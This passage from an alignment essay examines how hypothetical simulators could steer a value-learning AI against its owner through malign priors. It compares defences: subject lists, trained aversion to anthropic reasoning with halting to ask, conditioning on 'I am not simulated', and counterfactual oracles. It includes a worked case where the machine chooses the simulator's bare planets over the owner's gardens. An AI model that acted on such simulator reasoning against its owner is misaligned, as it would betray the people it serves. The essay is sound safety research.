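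The limits on utility and probability help against unlikely simulators who make enormous threats, but they help much less when the simulation hypothesis is the more probable one. If it led the plain hypothesis by more than about 20 bits, the plain hypothesis would itself fall below the probability floor.

A list of permitted subjects avoids the need to define a simulation. A machine that only grows tomatoes could have a list containing soil, weather, pests and the tomato plant. This list would exclude zoos, mumans and encrypted computations without anyone having to think of them. But a value learner has to infer what a woman wants from what she does, so its list must include at least one mind. Once the list permits hypotheses about why she waters the tomatoes, it also permits the hypothesis that Mu is controlling her.

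The designers could restrict the machine to a crude model in which the owner's preferences over crops have no cause. This would exclude Mu without mentioning it, but it would also exclude the neighbour who waters the tomatoes as a favour, the owner's change of heart after a bad harvest, and the scripted owner in the virtual garden. The designers would give up most of what they wanted from value learning, though that might be a good trade-off for a machine with one small task.

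### Making the subject aversive

The commenter who argued with Kosoy about the Holy One proposed to rely on the machine's motives instead. He thinks people come to want things by building a predictive model of the world from a mass of unlabelled observations, and matching many labelled examples of what is good to concepts in that model. A Holy One who learned this way would like helping El'Azar, the wizard who greets her. She would also like helping whoever summoned her and saving the cosmos.

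Normally all three motives favour the same plan. They conflict if she decides that someone other than El'Azar summoned her, and a plan can then seem good in one respect and awful in another. The commenter thinks that in people the vivid and concrete motive tends to win. In the garden, the machine's wish to help the woman standing by the tomato bed would usually outweigh its wish to help whatever ultimately causes its camera images.

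He wanted a stronger guarantee than that for an AI. The AI would have a concept of rebuilding its view of the world on anthropic arguments, which reason from the fact that one is this particular observer rather than another, and it would be averse to any line of thought that matched the concept. If a matching line of thought was also attractive, for instance because a task needed some philosophy, the AI would halt and ask, and the answer would adjust what counts as a match. He allowed that this might not be good enough for an eventual superintelligence, but thought it might do for a superhuman system used as a step towards one.

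Unlike a confidence threshold, this mechanism stops the machine before it reaches a conclusion. When the machine asks its owner whether it should start reasoning about why it is this observer, it still takes her to be its owner and has no reason to discount her reply. If it already believed in mumans, it would learn nothing from asking her.

The designers also avoid writing a formal definition of a simulation, because the machine learns the concept from examples and corrections. The concept covers a way of reasoning, so it need not distinguish a muman from a zoo. The designers must still get the concept's boundary right in cases that nobody trained the machine on. If the boundary is too wide, the machine may refuse to consider that it is in the virtual garden, since "programmers would test a machine like me" is an argument from its own position. If it is too narrow, the machine might still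 conclude that simulators exist, either by reading it in a novel or through ordinary physics, if metacosmology did explain the constants.

Kosoy accepted that some form of training might produce such an aversion but said it was "not trivial". The dilemma she raised about confidence thresholds also applies to halting when motives conflict, because the designers have to decide how much conflict the machine may ignore.

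Her warning against relying on an AI that is too weak for metacosmology may apply here too. Such a defence is "not robust to scale", meaning that it may work for today's system and fail for a stronger one. A brilliant machine could still have an aversion to thinking about something, but an aversion that depends on recognising a pattern gets weaker as the machine finds new routes to the same conclusion. Stronger machines would also have more reason to pursue the subject. Suppose the aversion is worth 0.1 on a scale where the future of the million planets is worth 1. A machine that sees a 5% chance that the reasoning will change its decision, and so save that future, values the reasoning at 0.05 and leaves it alone. A machine with a better grasp of metacosmology might put the chance at 30%. It would then have strong motives both to pursue the reasoning and to avoid it, so it would halt and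 ask, and it would keep doing so for as long as the subject seemed important.

The commenter was pessimistic about Kosoy's plan, which is to let the AI reason about anthropics and try to ensure that it reaches good conclusions. The commenter's proposal requires less control over the AI's beliefs but a great deal of control over its motives.

### Acting as if unsimulated

A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* suspects that malign priors are "decision theory problems much more than epistemic problems", and that an agent could decline to do what the simulators want. This suggests letting the agent believe whatever the evidence supports and changing only its decision rule.

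In a forum exchange about how to define optimal performance for an AI, someone similarly proposed that the AI be expected to know, as a fixed fact about its environment, that it is not in a simulation. The optimal system then predicts what would follow its training data on Earth if Earth is not a simulation. Under another definition, the optimal system predicts what would follow that data across the whole multiverse, which makes the simulators' influence part of the right answer.

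Write N for the proposition "I am not simulated". Dewey's rule becomes

Σ_h P(h | past, a, N) · Σ_U P(U | h, N) · U(h)

N appears twice because the machine uses its beliefs both to predict the results of its action and to infer its utility function. Applying the condition to only one of these uses gives a different machine. In the earlier decision about a million planets, with the simulation hypothesis at 99%, the owner wants gardens and values all of them together at 1. The simulator wants bare planets and will spare the garden on one simulated planet if the machine obeys.

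| Condition applied to | Value of gardens | Value of bare planets | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.01 | 0.99 | Bare |
| Forecasts only | 0.01 | 0.99 | Bare |
| Values only | 0.01 | 0.00000099 | Gardens |
| Both | 1 | 0 | Gardens |

The second row has the same numbers as the first but is a worse result for the owner. Without the condition, a simulated machine serves the simulator's interest in the real planets only if it considers what its unsimulated counterpart will do. With the condition on its forecasts, it assumes that it is deciding about the real planets and applies the simulator's utility function to them directly. A designer who told the machine to act as if its world were real, but overlooked how it learns values, would therefore make the simulator's task easier.

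Applying the condition to values alone makes the machine an agent that knows its utility function, so the high stakes of the unsimulated world protect it. A large enough offer from the simulators would overcome that protection. If they promised two million simulated gardens, bare planets would be worth 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 and the machine would accept. With the condition in both places, no offer or threat from a simulator affects the calculation.

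The rule also works no matter how probable the simulators are. Conditioning on N removes every hypothesis in which N is false and rescales the probabilities of the rest, so it doesn't matter whether the simulators' lead is one bit or 262.

Conditioning in both places leads to the same choices as a filter that deletes the simulation hypotheses, and it needs the same definition of which hypotheses count as simulation hypotheses. Its advantage is that it leaves the machine's beliefs intact. The machine can keep revising its view of the world, and it would notice if physicists found that simulators explained the physical constants. It could warn the owner only if a separate part of it reported its beliefs, because if it chose its words by the conditional rule, it would talk as if nobody were simulating it.

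Another participant in the forum exchange objected that an AI that assumes it is not in a simulation seems defective, and that designers should not make an AI assume things that may be false. The assumption might also prevent the AI from trading with agents in other universes. The proposer replied that an obedient AI could protect people now and give them time to work out such trades later. Simulators who interfere control everything in their simulation and can make our AIs do what they like however they are designed, so the assumption does little harm in the worlds where it is false.

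The proposer also argued that an AI with unlimited data would learn the truth about any simulators who matter, because it would eventually see them intervene. But this argument doesn't cover simulators who never intervene, and they also matter to a value learner.

#### Events that designers can point to

Armstrong has worked on methods for making an agent act as though some event had not occurred, or could not occur, while its beliefs stay accurate. Call the event X. The designers replace the utility function U with one that equals U if X does not happen and a constant c if it does. The expected value of an action a is then

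P(not X) · E[U | a, not X] + P(X) · c

If the agent cannot influence the probability of X, its action affects only the term E[U | a, not X]. It therefore chooses the action that would be best if X never happened, even if it is almost certain that X will happen.

One application is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. A random device sometimes erases an answer before anyone reads it, and an automatic process scores the erased answer against what really happens. The oracle gets credit only for erased answers, so it answers every question as if nobody will read the answer and has no reason to manipulate its readers. Here X is the event that someone reads the answer.

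In another version, the agent's utility counts only if thermal noise causes an "on" signal in a wire to arrive as "off". The agent assigns this an extremely low probability but acts as if it had happened, because its actions make no difference to its utility otherwise. The flip only has to be possible, whereas the oracle's device has to fire now and then so that there is something to score.

In both cases the designers built the thing they refer to, so they can write "if the eraser fired" in the agent's code and know which piece of hardware they mean.

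The formula still makes sense if X is "I am simulated". One of its requirements is easy to meet, since the machine's actions do not cause it to have been simulated, although simulators may decide whether to run it by predicting what it will do. But the designers have no physical event they can use to define X. If they put an eraser in the garden shed, a faithful simulation of the garden will contain a simulated shed with a simulated eraser that fires at the same moments. Any event defined by what happens at a device in the garden will happen in both places. To distinguish the real event from the simulated one, the designers have to specify which world the device is in, which requires one of the criteria for a simulation hypothesis that failed as filters.

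The forum proposal suggested a possible way around this for systems that learn from human judgement. If the people who supply the examples assumed they were not in a simulation, the machine would learn to do the same without a formal definition. This could work for an imitator, which only has to do what such a person would do. It might even assign some probability to being simulated, if the person it imitates does, and still act sensibly. A value learner, however, would treat the same examples as evidence about what their author wants, and a muman would also behave as if nobody were simulating her.
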